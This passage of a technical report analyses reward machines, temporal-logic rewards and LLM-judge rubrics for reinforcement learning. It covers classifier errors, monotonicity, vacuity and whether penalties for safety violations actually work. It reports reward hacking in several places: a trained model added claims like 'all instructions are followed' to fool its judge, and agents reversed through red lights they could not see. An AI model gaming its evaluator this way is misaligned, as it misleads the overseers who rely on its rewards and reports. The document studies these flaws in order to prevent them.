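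In the delivery task, removing the edge helps little. The label {g, h} now takes the machine to u₁, and if the robot stays at home, a correct {h} at the next step triggers the reward. The false delivery takes one step longer, but its chance over 50 steps is still about 39%. No reachability check can flag this, because the machine must reward a pickup followed by an arrival, and the false report makes the episode look like one.

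The alternative is to reject impossible label sets before the machine reads them, which makes the proof that the edge is dead valid again. The designer has to decide what the machine receives instead:

- Keeping g and deleting h moves the machine to u₁, which leads to the same false delivery.
- Deleting g and keeping h leaves the machine in u₀, as it should when the robot is at home.
- Replacing the whole label with the empty one also leaves it in u₀, but if the label was {g, h, v}, this erases a report of a red-light violation.

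If the filter deletes only g, a false pickup at home passes the filter only when the detector for h fails at the same step. That happens about once in 10,000 steps, and the chance of a false reward over 50 steps falls to about 0.5%. The filter is clearly the better repair for this task. But it also deletes a correct g when the classifier falsely reports h at the depot, so about 1% of real pickups would be missed. And if someone left a package at the robot's home, the constraint would be false and the filter would delete the correct g for that pickup.

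The belief tracking of Parac and Ardon is a softer version of this filter, because it gives impossible label sets a prior probability of zero. Belief therefore never moves along an edge that only impossible label sets can trigger, whatever the classifier outputs. It can still move along the wrong edge if a possible label set triggers that edge. Suppose the prior probability is 0.1 for being at home and 0.1 for collecting the package, and the detectors are 99% accurate. After the classifier reports {g, h}, "at home" and "collecting the package" are equally likely, and about 48% of the belief moves to u₁. If the classifier then reports {h}, the robot receives about 0.44 of the reward for a delivery it never made.

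### Parts of a formula that never matter

A dead edge in a machine does nothing. The corresponding fault in a temporal formula is vacuity, where some subformula never affects whether the formula is true. Gurfinkel and Chechik cite researchers at IBM who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

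*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes an automatic way to find idle occurrences of a proposition, meaning those that don't affect when the formula is true. The method first rewrites the formula so that negations apply only to single propositions. It then replaces one occurrence of a proposition (or of its negation) with "false" and checks whether the original formula implies the new one. The replacement can only make the formula harder to satisfy, so if the implication holds, the two formulas are equivalent and the occurrence is idle. It is important to replace one occurrence at a time, because replacing every occurrence of a proposition at once can hide the formula's dependence on it. For example, (G p) ∨ (G ¬p) means that p never changes, so it depends on p, yet replacing every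 p with "true" makes the formula true, and so does replacing every p with "false".

Their worked example concerns a car:

F₁₀((speed > 100) ∨ F₁₀(speed > 80)),

where F₁₀ means "within 10 time units". The condition "speed > 100" is idle, because a car that is going faster than 100 is also going faster than 80, and that already satisfies the second half. But if an analyst replaces the two conditions with unrelated propositions a and b, the check finds no vacuity. A trace with a true once and b never true satisfies the formula only because of a. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore split the speeds into ranges that do not overlap. They keep a for speeds above 100, introduce c for speeds above 80 and up to 100, and replace b with a ∨ c. The check then finds that the first a is idle.

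Some verdicts need such an assumption about the labels and others don't.

| Formula | Idle part | Label constraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| p ∨ F p | the first p | none |
| p ∧ G p | the first p | none |
| F(p → G p) | all of it, since the formula is always true | none |
| F(a ∨ F b), with a for "speed > 100" and b for "speed > 80" | a | a never holds without b |
| G(q → F r), with q for "a request arrives" and r for "an answer is given" | r | q never holds |

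The verdicts in the first three rows hold for any classifier. The fourth depends on how the system obtains its labels. If code compares one speed estimate with both thresholds, a never appears without b, even if the estimate is wrong. If the system asks a vision-language model two separate questions, "Is the car going faster than 100?" and "Is it going faster than 80?", the answers can contradict each other. Deleting the "idle" condition would then change the reward. In the last row, the formula as a whole is sound, but an episode without requests satisfies it automatically. If this formula were a reward, an agent that ignored every request would still receive full reward if the classifier missed them all.

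The third row comes from a real mistake. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people to formalise the requirement that a car's speed should go over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote "if the speed is over 100, it stays there" instead of "the speed is over 100 and stays there". The "if" version is satisfied if the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds. If there is no such moment, the car was above 100 throughout, which also satisfies it. Used as a reward, this formula would reward any behaviour.

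Such errors were common. In a separate study, 20 people with little experience of writing requirements and 10 from industry wrote specifications with a graphical tool. Of the 87 specifications that Dokhanchi and colleagues checked, 5 were always true or never true, 9 had a redundant condition, and 5 more were vacuous, so 22% had a fault that a program could find without knowing what the author meant. Most checks were quick, but one took 11 hours because reasoning about exact time limits is slow. On formulas where they could ignore the time limits, the check ran 36 to 333 times faster. The formulas in this kind of reward usually count steps or have no time limits, so running time should rarely be an obstacle.

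### Checking machines that language models write

Language models now write many skeletons, and they make some of the same mistakes. In Parac and Ardon's experiment, 114 of the 120 machines matched an expert's, and some of the six malformed machines were non-deterministic. When the model received the experts' propositions instead of writing its own, all 120 matched.

Two machines counted as equivalent if they had the same minimal accepting label sequences of up to 15 steps. A joint search over pairs of states, one from each machine, would cover sequences of every length. Both methods need a correct machine for comparison. A designer who needs a model to write the machine usually doesn't have a correct one. Reachability and determinism checks don't need a reference machine, and a determinism check would have caught at least some of the six failures.

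Determinism can also depend on a label constraint. In the grid world, the guards "red and circle" and "green and circle" exclude each other only because no object has two colours. The prompt to the model includes this constraint and also requires that no combination of true and false propositions satisfy two guards. A machine with these two guards meets that requirement only if the constraint holds. If a classifier reports red, green and circle together, both guards are true and the program has to choose between the edges somehow.

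Reachability checks miss many other errors. When Parac and Ardon asked for a single machine instead of one per sub-goal, the model failed in all 30 runs on three robotic tasks whose sub-goals could be completed in several orders. If a machine accepts "drawer, then window" but omits "window, then drawer", its accepting state is still reachable, so the machine passes the check.

Creus Castanver and colleagues use a critic model that works from a written checklist. The list covers format, missing events, penalties for lost progress and whether the order of the states fits the task. It also tells the critic to verify that there are "no unreachable states or unintentional loops". The critic's verdict, either "no changes needed" or "changes required", is an opinion about the graph, not a proof. On a machine with five states the opinion is probably right most of the time, but a graph search takes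 less compute than querying a model and cannot overlook an unreachable state. Loops that give reward repeatedly need a different check. Creus Castanver and colleagues suggest formal verification as future work, so that the system could correct its machines without human help.

However, a critic or a person can use knowledge of the task to detect faults that no graph search will find. In one task with a locked door, the agent could pick up the key and then drop it, but the generated machine had no transition for dropping it. The machine was a valid graph, and only a person who knew that agents in this environment can drop keys noticed the mistake.

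## Monotonicity: whether meeting more criteria can lower the reward

A machine whose reward is reachable can still give a lower reward for better behaviour. Suppose a designer wants the delivery machine's guards to be mutually exclusive, and so writes g ∧ ¬h ∧ ¬v on the edge from u₀ to u₁ and leaves the machine in u₀ on every other label without v. The trace {g}, {h} still earns the reward. But if the first label is {g, h}, the machine does not register the pickup, stays in u₀ at both steps and gives no reward. Adding h, which the designer wants, removes the reward. The robot cannot be at home and at the depot at once, but one false report of h at the depot is enough to produce this label.

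This machine is not monotone. A checklist reward is monotone if meeting one more desired criterion, or avoiding one more forbidden one, never lowers an answer's reward when nothing else changes.

For temporal skeletons, the definition of monotonicity has to compare whole traces. Kuperberg (2022), in *Positive First-order Logic on Words and Graphs*, ranks one trace below another if they have the same length and each label of the first is a subset of the matching label of the second. This order treats every proposition as desired. To account for forbidden propositions as well, we can define λ ≤ λ′ to mean that the traces have the same length and, at every step, λ′ contains all the desired propositions in λ and no forbidden ones that λ lacks. A reward R is monotone if R(λ) ≤ R(λ′) whenever λ ≤ λ′, that is, whenever λ′ is at least as good as λ at every step.

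### Checking weights, formulas and machines

A weighted-sum reward is monotone if no desired criterion has a negative weight and no forbidden one has a positive weight. Some rubrics also clip the total to between 0 and 1, as the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does. Clipping preserves monotonicity, but when penalties have reduced an answer's reward to 0, correcting one of the penalized faults may not raise it.

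The signs of the weights are not enough to establish monotonicity when criteria interact. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a criterion in full only if its prerequisites hold. A failed prerequisite multiplies the criterion's contribution by 0.6 or 0.2, depending on its importance, and a failed "activation" condition multiplies it by 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with this reward averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 when trained with a plain weighted sum.

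If all the weights are positive, the reward is still monotone. But suppose "gives clinical advice" has weight +1 and activates the penalty "omits a warning about uncertainty", with weight −2. An answer with neither advice nor a warning gets 0 from these two criteria. If it adds advice without a warning, it gets −1, so it loses reward by meeting a positively weighted criterion. The designer may well intend this, but nobody could see it from the weight of "gives clinical advice" alone.

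For a temporal formula, the check starts by pushing negations inward until they apply only to single propositions. The rules are mechanical:

- ¬(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ, and ¬(φ ∨ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ.
- ¬F φ becomes G ¬φ, and ¬G φ becomes F ¬φ.
- ¬X φ becomes the weak next of ¬φ.
- ¬(φ U ψ) becomes "¬ψ holds up to and including the first step where ¬φ holds, or to the end if there is none". Logicians call this operator "release".

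The check treats an implication q → φ as ¬q ∨ φ. The formula passes if, after this substitution, every desired proposition occurs only un-negated and every forbidden one only negated. The delivery formula, F(g ∧ X F h) ∧ G ¬v, passes without any substitution.

A formula can fail this test and still be monotone. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example of a formula that requires p ∧ ¬p at every step, which is never true, so changing p can't make it go from true to false. They prove that deciding monotonicity exactly is as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. Rewriting the formula doesn't always help. Kuperberg constructed a monotone property that ordinary first-order logic can express but no negation-free formula can, and Moreau (2024), in *Positive and monotone fragments of FO and LTL*, found one that uses a single proposition. Moreau also proved that negation-free first-order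 logic and negation-free temporal logic have the same expressive power, so some monotone temporal formulas can't be rewritten without negation either.

The analyst can check monotonicity exactly by running two copies of the machine from the start state. At each step, the first copy reads a label and the second reads one that is at least as good. This allows three of the four combinations of truth values for each proposition, so three propositions give 27 pairs of labels. If the copies can reach a pair of states in which the first has accepted and the second has not, the machine is not monotone, and the path to that pair is a counterexample. Otherwise, the machine is monotone for traces of every length. Kuperberg uses an equivalent construction to prove that checking monotonicity takes polynomial time for deterministic automata.

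For the delivery machine, the search reaches 10 of the 16 pairs of states, and the second copy is not behind the first in any of them. For the faulty version above, it finds a counterexample in two steps. The first copy reads {g} and ends up in u₁, while the second reads {g, h} and ends up in u₀. Both then read {h}, and only the first copy reaches u_A.

If a machine gives rewards at several steps, the analyst can assign each step of the search a length equal to the second copy's reward minus the first's. The total reward is monotone if no path from the start has a negative length. A standard shortest-path algorithm can check this.

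### Errors in one direction only

Monotonicity makes some classifier errors harmless. If a temporal formula φ passes the check on negations and λ ≤ λ′, then whenever φ holds at a step of λ, it also holds at the same step of λ′. The proof is by induction on the structure of φ, and Kuperberg gives the version for first-order logic.

- If φ is a desired proposition, it is in λ's label, so it is also in that of λ′.
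- If φ is ¬q for a forbidden q, then λ's label lacks q, so that of λ′ does too.
- If φ is a conjunction or disjunction, the parts that hold on λ also hold on λ′, because the claim is already proved for them.
- If φ is X ψ, then λ has a next step where ψ holds. The traces have the same length, so λ′ has that step too, and ψ holds there.
- If φ is ψ U χ, take the step of λ where χ holds and the earlier steps where ψ holds. The same steps work for λ′.

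The operators F, G, weak next and release go the same way.

Let λ be the true trace of an episode and λ̂ the reported one. If the classifier makes no false positives on desired propositions and no false negatives on forbidden ones, then λ̂ ≤ λ. Any formula that passed the check and holds on λ̂ therefore also holds on λ, so the agent receives the reward only when the true trace satisfies the formula. If the classifier instead makes no false negatives on desired propositions and no false positives on forbidden ones, then λ ≤ λ̂, and the agent receives the reward whenever the true trace satisfies the formula. For a monotone reward with many possible values, the reward computed from λ̂ is at most the reward for λ under the first pair of conditions, and at least that reward under the second.

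In the delivery task, each kind of error can do only one kind of damage.

| Error | Can reward an unearned delivery | Can withhold an earned reward |
|---|---|---|
| False positive for g or h | yes | no |
| False negative for g or h | no | yes |
| False positive for v | no | yes |
| False negative for v | yes | no |

Of the six error rates for the three propositions, only the false-positive rates for g and h and the false-negative rate for v matter for unearned rewards. A designer who cares most about preventing unearned rewards should make the detectors for g and h hard to trigger and the detector for v easy to trigger, even if this lowers their overall accuracy. This can go too far, because a detector that never reports g makes no false positives but also prevents the robot from earning any reward.

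### A proposition that is both desired and forbidden

Some tasks need a proposition in both roles. Suppose a robot has to visit a red object (r) before it touches a blue one (b), and then visit the blue one:

¬b U (r ∧ X F b).

Here b occurs once negated and once un-negated, and errors in either direction can now do both kinds of damage.

| True trace | Reported trace | Error about b | Earned | Rewarded |
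|---|---|---|---|---|
| {r}, { } | {r}, {b} | false positive | no | yes |
| {b}, {r}, {b} | { }, {r}, {b} | false negative | no | yes |
| { }, {r}, {b} | {b}, {r}, {b} | false positive | yes | no |
| {r}, {b} | {r}, { } | false negative | yes | no |

No single threshold for a blue detector can prevent both of the unearned rewards, unless the detector is perfect.

Such tasks are common. Parac and Ardon use one in which the agent must visit six objects, always red before blue and blue before green, so blue and green each occur in both roles. When they flipped 2% of the labels at random and the system treated the labels as correct, the success rate on this task fell to 55%. On a task with no proposition in both roles, where the agent visits three colours in order and avoids triangles, it fell only to 70%. But the first task also involves more objects, so its length may explain the difference.

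The repair is to use two detectors for blue, each cautious in a different direction. Let b_sure be a detector with no false positives and b_maybe one with no false negatives, and write

¬b_maybe U (r ∧ X F b_sure).

The formula now has b_sure only un-negated and b_maybe only negated, so it passes the check. With perfect labels, both would always agree with b, and the formula would mean the same as the original. The one-sided result therefore applies. If the detector for r also has no false positives, every rewarded episode satisfied the original task. But uncertainty always counts against the robot. A doubtful sighting of blue before red ends its chance of a reward, and a doubtful sighting of blue after red doesn't complete the task.

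*Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (2018) uses a similar method for unfinished designs, in which some propositions have no known value yet. It replaces each negated proposition with a new one and checks the formula twice, once with the unknown values set pessimistically and once optimistically. A reward can use the same two checks. The optimistic formula swaps b_sure and b_maybe and uses a detector for r with no false negatives. An episode earned the reward if the pessimistic formula holds, and did not if the optimistic formula fails. A person could review the episodes that neither check decides.

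The easiest way to get two detectors is to set two thresholds on one classifier's score, for example 0.95 for b_sure and 0.05 for b_maybe. As with the two speed thresholds, this rules out contradictory answers, which a language model could give if asked two separate questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language-model judges were sensitive to the framing of a prompt.

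### Expected reward when the judge makes mistakes

Real judges rarely err in only one direction. They can still preserve monotonicity on average. Let m_j be 1 if an answer meets criterion j and 0 if not. The true positive rate, TPR_j, is the chance that the judge credits the criterion when the answer meets it, and the false positive rate, FPR_j, is the chance when the answer does not. If nothing else about the answer affects the verdict, the chance of credit is

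FPR_j + (TPR_j − FPR_j) · m_j,

which is also Parac and Ardon's model of a noisy detector. The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of these chances, whether or not the errors are independent. Meeting criterion j therefore changes the expected reward in proportion to w_j · (TPR_j − FPR_j). It follows that, if the weights have the right signs, monotonicity survives in expectation exactly when every criterion with a positive or negative weight has a TPR at least as high as its FPR. If a forbidden criterion with a negative weight had a TPR below its FPR, doing the forbidden thing would raise the expected reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, derive the same formula for judges that give continuous scores. They call the difference between the average scores of answers that do and do not meet a criterion its reward gain, and this equals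 TPR − FPR for yes-or-no verdicts. For a single yes-or-no reward, the sign of this difference also decides whether training improves or degrades the model, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?*

The condition that the judge's TPR exceed its FPR is mild. Even Qwen3-30B-A3B, the least accurate judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, probably meets it on average. Of its verdicts on medical questions, 61.9% agreed with a panel of stronger models, 37.1% wrongly credited a criterion and 1.0% wrongly denied credit. These figures imply that the panel judged between 1.0% and 62.9% of the criteria met. The judge's TPR exceeded its FPR if that share was between about 1.6% and 62.3%, which is nearly the whole range. But monotonicity requires the condition to hold for each criterion, not just on average. Fan and colleagues measured the gain separately for each criterion, using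 yes-or-no verdicts from Mistral-7B, and found a mean of 0.71 and a variance of 0.14. That spread is wide, although part of it must be sampling noise because they computed each gain within one group of candidate answers.

Unequal gains can put answers in the wrong order even when the expected reward is monotone, because monotonicity only compares an answer with one that meets all the same criteria and more. If the weights and false positive rates are equal, an answer that meets two criteria with gains of 0.3 each has a lower expected reward than one that meets a different criterion with a gain of 0.9. Fan and colleagues found that the judge's continuous scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when the unequal gains favoured the answer that met more criteria, and 86.4% when they favoured the one that met fewer. Rescaling the scores to equalise the gains lowered the share of groups ranked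 entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Some rubrics give a reward of 1 if the judge credits every criterion and 0 otherwise. These rubrics are also monotone, since crediting one more criterion can never turn a 1 into a 0. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, each with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20. If the errors are independent, the expected rewards are as follows.

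| Criteria met | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |

The all-or-nothing entries are products, so an answer that meets four criteria and misses one gets 0.95⁴ × 0.20 ≈ 0.16. Under the weighted sum, missing one criterion lowers the reward by only 0.15, which the answer may recover elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this problem for critical criteria, where a model can make up the loss by satisfying easier ones. The all-or-nothing reward prevents this, but an answer that meets all five criteria still gets no reward 23% of the time. With 20 criteria, that rises to 64%.

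If the judge's errors are not independent, the weighted sums stay the same, but the all-or-nothing figures become ranges. An answer that meets all five criteria averages between 0.75 and 0.95. An answer that meets four averages at most 0.20, because it is rewarded only if the judge credits the unmet criterion by mistake.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used an all-or-nothing reward to train Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, and fine-tuned another copy of the model as the judge. The judge's F1 score for agreement with human graders rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. F1 combines precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right, with recall, which is the TPR. The all-or-nothing reward depends heavily on both the TPR and the FPR, but the F1 score alone doesn't determine either. If answers meet half of all criteria, an F1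 of 0.728 is consistent with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.66, and also with 0.60 and 0.05. With five criteria and independent errors, a judge with the first pair of rates would reward 77% of perfect answers and 54% of those that miss one criterion, while a judge with the second pair would reward 8% and 0.6%.

The all-or-nothing reward raised the model's average score on the AdvancedIF benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1, while rewarding the fraction of criteria met raised it only to 53.6. He et al. suggest two reasons. The benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward trains for exactly what the benchmark measures. The fractional reward may also be noisier, because it depends on each individual verdict.

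With the error rates in the table, noise can explain little of the difference, and the match with the benchmark seems the more likely reason. The gap between meeting five criteria and meeting four is about 1.5 standard deviations of the all-or-nothing reward and 1.4 of the weighted sum. Between four criteria and three, the gap is 0.4 standard deviations for the all-or-nothing reward and 1.2 for the weighted sum, so the weighted sum is much more informative there. The fractional reward did better on one of the benchmark's three parts, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4 against 56.4.

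### When one criterion affects the verdict on another

All these calculations assume that the verdict on a criterion depends only on whether the answer meets it. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues saw this assumption fail when the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which led the judge to credit criteria that the answers did not meet. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against such claims and one against answers that break off early, and report that this solved the problem.

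Meeting a genuine criterion could have a similar but negative side effect. For example, adding a caveat might make a judge less likely to see that the answer gives a clear recommendation. Suppose the caveat is an optional criterion of weight 0.3, the recommendation is an essential one of weight 1.0, and TPR − FPR is 0.75 for the caveat. Adding the caveat then raises the expected reward from its own criterion by 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 before normalisation. If it also lowers the chance of credit for the recommendation by more than 22.5 percentage points, the better answer gets a lower expected reward. Neither check would reveal this, because all the weights are positive and each criterion may have a TPR well above its FPR.

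A designer can test for it by taking pairs of answers that differ in only one criterion and checking whether the verdicts on the other criteria change. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) uses a similar design, in which three language models scored original and altered texts on several aspects of quality.

The other criteria in the judge's prompt can also affect a verdict, even if the answer stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on medical conversations when the judge was given one criterion at a time and when it was given up to ten together. For Qwen3-32B, 89% of the individual verdicts agreed, but the two methods gave identical verdicts on every criterion for only 36% of conversations. The differences were not random noise, since repeated runs of the same method agreed at least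 98% of the time. Judging each criterion in a separate query removes this effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so in its main experiments. Even with separate queries, one part of an answer can still affect how the judge assesses another part.

Psychologists call such spillover a halo effect when a good impression on one trait raises the scores on others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring as the correlation left between a judge's trait scores after a statistical adjustment. It averaged 0.26 across 12 language models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the most closely matched comparison, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters. A positive halo doesn't threaten monotonicity, because meeting one criterion makes credit for the others more likely. But it also raises the reward for criteria that the answer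 fails to meet. This is especially harmful when the reward is all-or-nothing, because the judge then has to detect a single missing criterion.

A related problem arises within a single criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed 53,447 verdicts in which the training judge gave credit and all three members of the stronger panel refused it. In 33% of them, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for only one. Such a criterion has no single false positive rate, because an answer that meets half of it is more likely to get credit than one that meets none. Splitting the criterion into two propositions joined with "and" in the skeleton moves the requirement that both be met from the judge to the explicit rules, where a static check can cover it.

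## No reward after a safety violation

In the delivery task, the clause G ¬v is there to make running a red light pointless. An analyst can check that it does so by looking for a set D of machine states with three properties:

- No edge leads out of D.
- No edge inside D gives a positive reward.
- From every state that the machine can reach, every label containing v gives no positive reward and leads into D.

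The backward search from the reachability check finds D, because the states it leaves unmarked form the largest set with the first two properties. The analyst then looks up every label containing v in every reachable state.

In the delivery machine, these states are u_A and u_R. Four of the eight labels contain v. From both u₀ and u₁, all four lead to u_R with a reward of 0, so the machine passes the check.

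The easiest mistake is to leave ¬v out of a guard. If the edge from u₀ to u₁ had the guard g instead of g ∧ ¬v, and took precedence over the rejecting edge, the machine would record the pickup but not the violation when it read the label {g, v}. Testing could easily miss this, because the robot rarely collects a package while running a red light. A label constraint can hide the same fault. In Parac and Ardon's task that forbids triangles, a designer might write "red and circle" on the first edge and "triangle" on the rejecting one, since every object has one shape. If a classifier labels a red object as both a circle and a triangle, both guards are true. With "red and not triangle" on the first edge, the machine rejects that label too.

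Parac and Ardon also prompt the language model to put a rule such as "never pick up X" inside the main machine, not in a separate one. This is sensible because a separate machine could reject while the main one kept running and gave reward, unless the rule for combining them prevented it.

### From reported violations to real ones

The proof holds for any classifier, but only for *reported* violations. Suppose the robot really runs a red light at step s, and let t be the first step, from s onwards, at which the machine would pay if no label contained v. The robot goes unpaid at step t if some label up to and including that step contains v. The report may therefore come late, as long as it comes before the machine pays or in the same label. (A false alarm before step s would also block the payment, but only by luck.)

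The steps from s to t are the detection window. In the successful five-step episode, with the light at step 4 changed to red, the robot arrives home at step 5, so the window is two steps long. A false report of h can end the window early, because the machine gives the reward when an arrival is reported.

The designer sets the length of the window by choosing when the machine gives reward. A machine that gives a little reward at every step leaves a window of one step, while one that gives a single reward at the end of the episode leaves the longest possible window. But agents usually learn more slowly from rare, late rewards.

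### Brief events and lasting evidence

A long window helps only if the violation leaves visible evidence. In the coffee task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a broken decoration would stay broken, so a camera could detect the pieces at any later step. Running a red light leaves no such evidence, so a picture taken two streets later would not show the violation.

Suppose the classifier misses a violation with probability β on each picture, and it classifies k pictures before the next reward. If its errors are independent, it misses the violation in all k pictures with probability βᵏ, which is 1 in 100,000 when β = 0.1 and k = 5. If it repeats the same mistake on every picture of the same scene, the probability stays at 0.1. Such repeated errors are a real danger because consecutive pictures are often nearly identical, and a fixed network gives similar outputs for similar pictures. They also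 distort belief updates, as in the gold-digging example.

Many classifiers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that 5% of violations are of a kind the classifier never recognises, and that it misses the rest independently on each look, at a rate that brings β to 0.1. Five looks then lower the overall miss probability from 10% to 5%, and further looks barely reduce it. An analyst who doesn't know how the errors are related can rely only on β as an upper bound, since the chance of missing on every look can't exceed the chance of missing on any one look.

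A window can also contain fewer model labels than steps. In Parac and Ardon's robotic manipulation task, the vision-language model labels every tenth frame and a program interpolates the rest. The model labels only about five frames in a 50-step window, and it can miss an event shorter than ten frames. The propositions in that task, such as "the drawer is open", describe lasting states, so the gaps matter less than they would for a red light.

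A model that sees more frames does not always miss fewer events. In another of Parac and Ardon's environments, the agent picks up boxes and balls, which then disappear from the room. The vision-language model received every frame of an episode and had to identify when each object disappeared, so it could use the later absence of a box as evidence. It missed 3.6% of box pickups. They then trained a small detector on the model's answers. The detector compares two consecutive frames, and only at steps where the agent takes the pickup action, but it missed only 1.6% of box pickups.

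### The cost of false alarms

The earlier result on one-sided errors shows that a false report of v can only withhold reward. Because u_R is absorbing, the robot loses the reward for the whole episode after one false report at any step. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per step and errors are independent, the machine enters u_R in 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, of 500-step episodes with no real violation. If the same harmless scenes keep setting off the detector, the false alarms cluster in fewer episodes. The share cannot exceed 50%, the sum of the rates over 500 steps, whether or not the errors are independent.

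In their experiment with randomly flipped labels, Parac and Ardon also measured how quickly errors accumulate. In the task with the forbidden triangles, flip rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5% put a machine that treated its labels as correct in the wrong state in 11%, 37% and 64% of episodes. Some of these errors concerned the coloured objects, not the triangles. Independent errors would produce nearly the same figures if a flip mattered at 20 to 23 steps per episode. The machine would therefore end up in the wrong state far more often in a task lasting hundreds of steps.

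Belief tracking made the agents more tolerant of flips. At a flip rate of 5%, they succeeded in 79% of episodes with it and 42% without it. But with belief tracking, the safety proof no longer applies to the reward, as explained earlier.

High accuracy does not guarantee that false alarms are rare. The vision-language model's labels for "the agent is on a triangle" were 99.5% accurate on the unaltered pictures, but their precision and recall imply a false alarm in about 0.4% of frames, or 0.18 per episode of average length. The small classifier that Parac and Ardon trained on these labels raised almost no false alarms.

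A designer can reduce false alarms without changing the classifier by querying it only when a violation is possible, as with the pickup detector. If the delivery robot spends 10 of its 500 steps in junctions and the program ignores the red-light detector elsewhere, false alarms stop about 1% of clean episodes instead of 39%. The program then needs a reliable way to detect when the robot is in a junction, for instance from a map and the robot's position.

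### Choosing the detector's threshold

Most detectors output a score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which a score is reported as a violation. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Suppose the scores of clean steps and of violations follow two normal distributions whose means are four standard deviations apart. Obeying the lights takes 500 steps, a shortcut that runs one red light takes 100, and the detector scores the violation only once. Assume also that errors are independent and all other labels are correct.

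| False alarms per step | Violations missed | Chance of payment, clean trip | Chance of payment, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 61% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 39% | 95% | 39% |

The first row has the most sensitive detector, and it is the only row in which running the red light earns more reward than obeying it. A 500-step trip almost always triggers a false alarm, so the robot does better to finish sooner and risk the detector catching the violation. The static proof holds in all three rows.

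When a violation stays visible for several looks, the designer can also choose to reject only after two reports in a row. With the detector in the first row, this rule lowers the share of clean trips stopped by false alarms from over 99% to about 5%, and a violation visible for five looks escapes about 0.25% of the time. Raising the threshold to the value in the last row also stops about 5% of clean trips, but the same violation escapes about 0.9% of the time. These figures again assume independent errors. If false alarms tend to persist from one step to the next, the rule helps much less. It is useless for a violation that gets only one look. It also needs extra machine states to remember the previous report, and the static claim becomes "no reward after two consecutive reports".

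### The Traffic Light experiment

In Li and colleagues' 2024 Traffic Light experiment, the agents that reversed through red lights could not see the violation because their only camera faced forwards. They could also have driven forwards, waited or made a U-turn, and the light stayed green or red for random periods.

Li and colleagues trained the classifiers on 2,000 episodes of random driving and then kept training them on the agent's own episodes, so that a shortage of data could not explain the errors. More data could not reveal the color of a light behind the camera. An unseen light was usually less than 50% likely to be red, so the most likely label was "no violation". Agents that took this label as fact therefore reversed through red lights. Agents that tracked probabilities over machine states faced the light and waited for green.

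The training rewards came from the true labels, so an agent that ran a red light did receive the penalty, but only when it returned home. The agent tracked the machine state incorrectly, and by the time it got home, its estimated state was the same whether the light had been red or green. This probably made it hard to connect the penalty with the crossing. The policy had its own memory, but training adjusted that memory over only four steps at a time.

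If the same classifier had determined the reward, a threshold below the chance of red would have caught every violation committed in reverse, but also flagged every reverse crossing on green. A designer who accepts these false alarms can make the rule explicit by forbidding a different event, "the robot entered the junction without a green light in view". Entering in reverse then always counts as a violation. A forward crossing on red goes undetected only if the classifier reports a green light that isn't there, and missing the red light is not enough.

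### Reward from before the violation

The check at the start of this section covers only what happens after a report. Suppose a designer splits the delivery reward into 0.5 for collecting the package and 0.5 for bringing it home. The machine still passes the check, but a robot that collects the package and then runs a red light keeps the first 0.5.

The reward machine in the Traffic Light experiment has a similar weakness. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, gives the exact rewards. The agent receives 1 for collecting the package, even after running a red light. It receives another 1 for returning home, or −1 if it has run a red light. An agent that has run a red light therefore totals 0 if it completes the trip, but 1 if it collects the package and stays out until the time limit. Discounting weakens the penalty further.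 With the discount factor of 0.97 from the 2024 experiments, collecting the package at step 10 and taking the penalty at step 30 still gives a return of about 0.34.

A stronger check bounds the total reward of any episode with a reported violation. The analyst adds a bit to the machine state. The bit starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when a label contains v, which at most doubles the number of states. The bound is the largest total reward along any path that ends with the bit at 1, and a standard longest-path calculation finds it. If a loop in the machine can give reward repeatedly, there may be no finite bound.

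| Machine | Can pay after a reported violation | Most that a violating episode can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery machine | no | 0 |
| Delivery machine with 0.5 for the pickup | no | 0.5 |
| The same, with −0.5 on the edge from u₁ to u_R | no | 0 |
| Traffic Light machine | yes | 1 |

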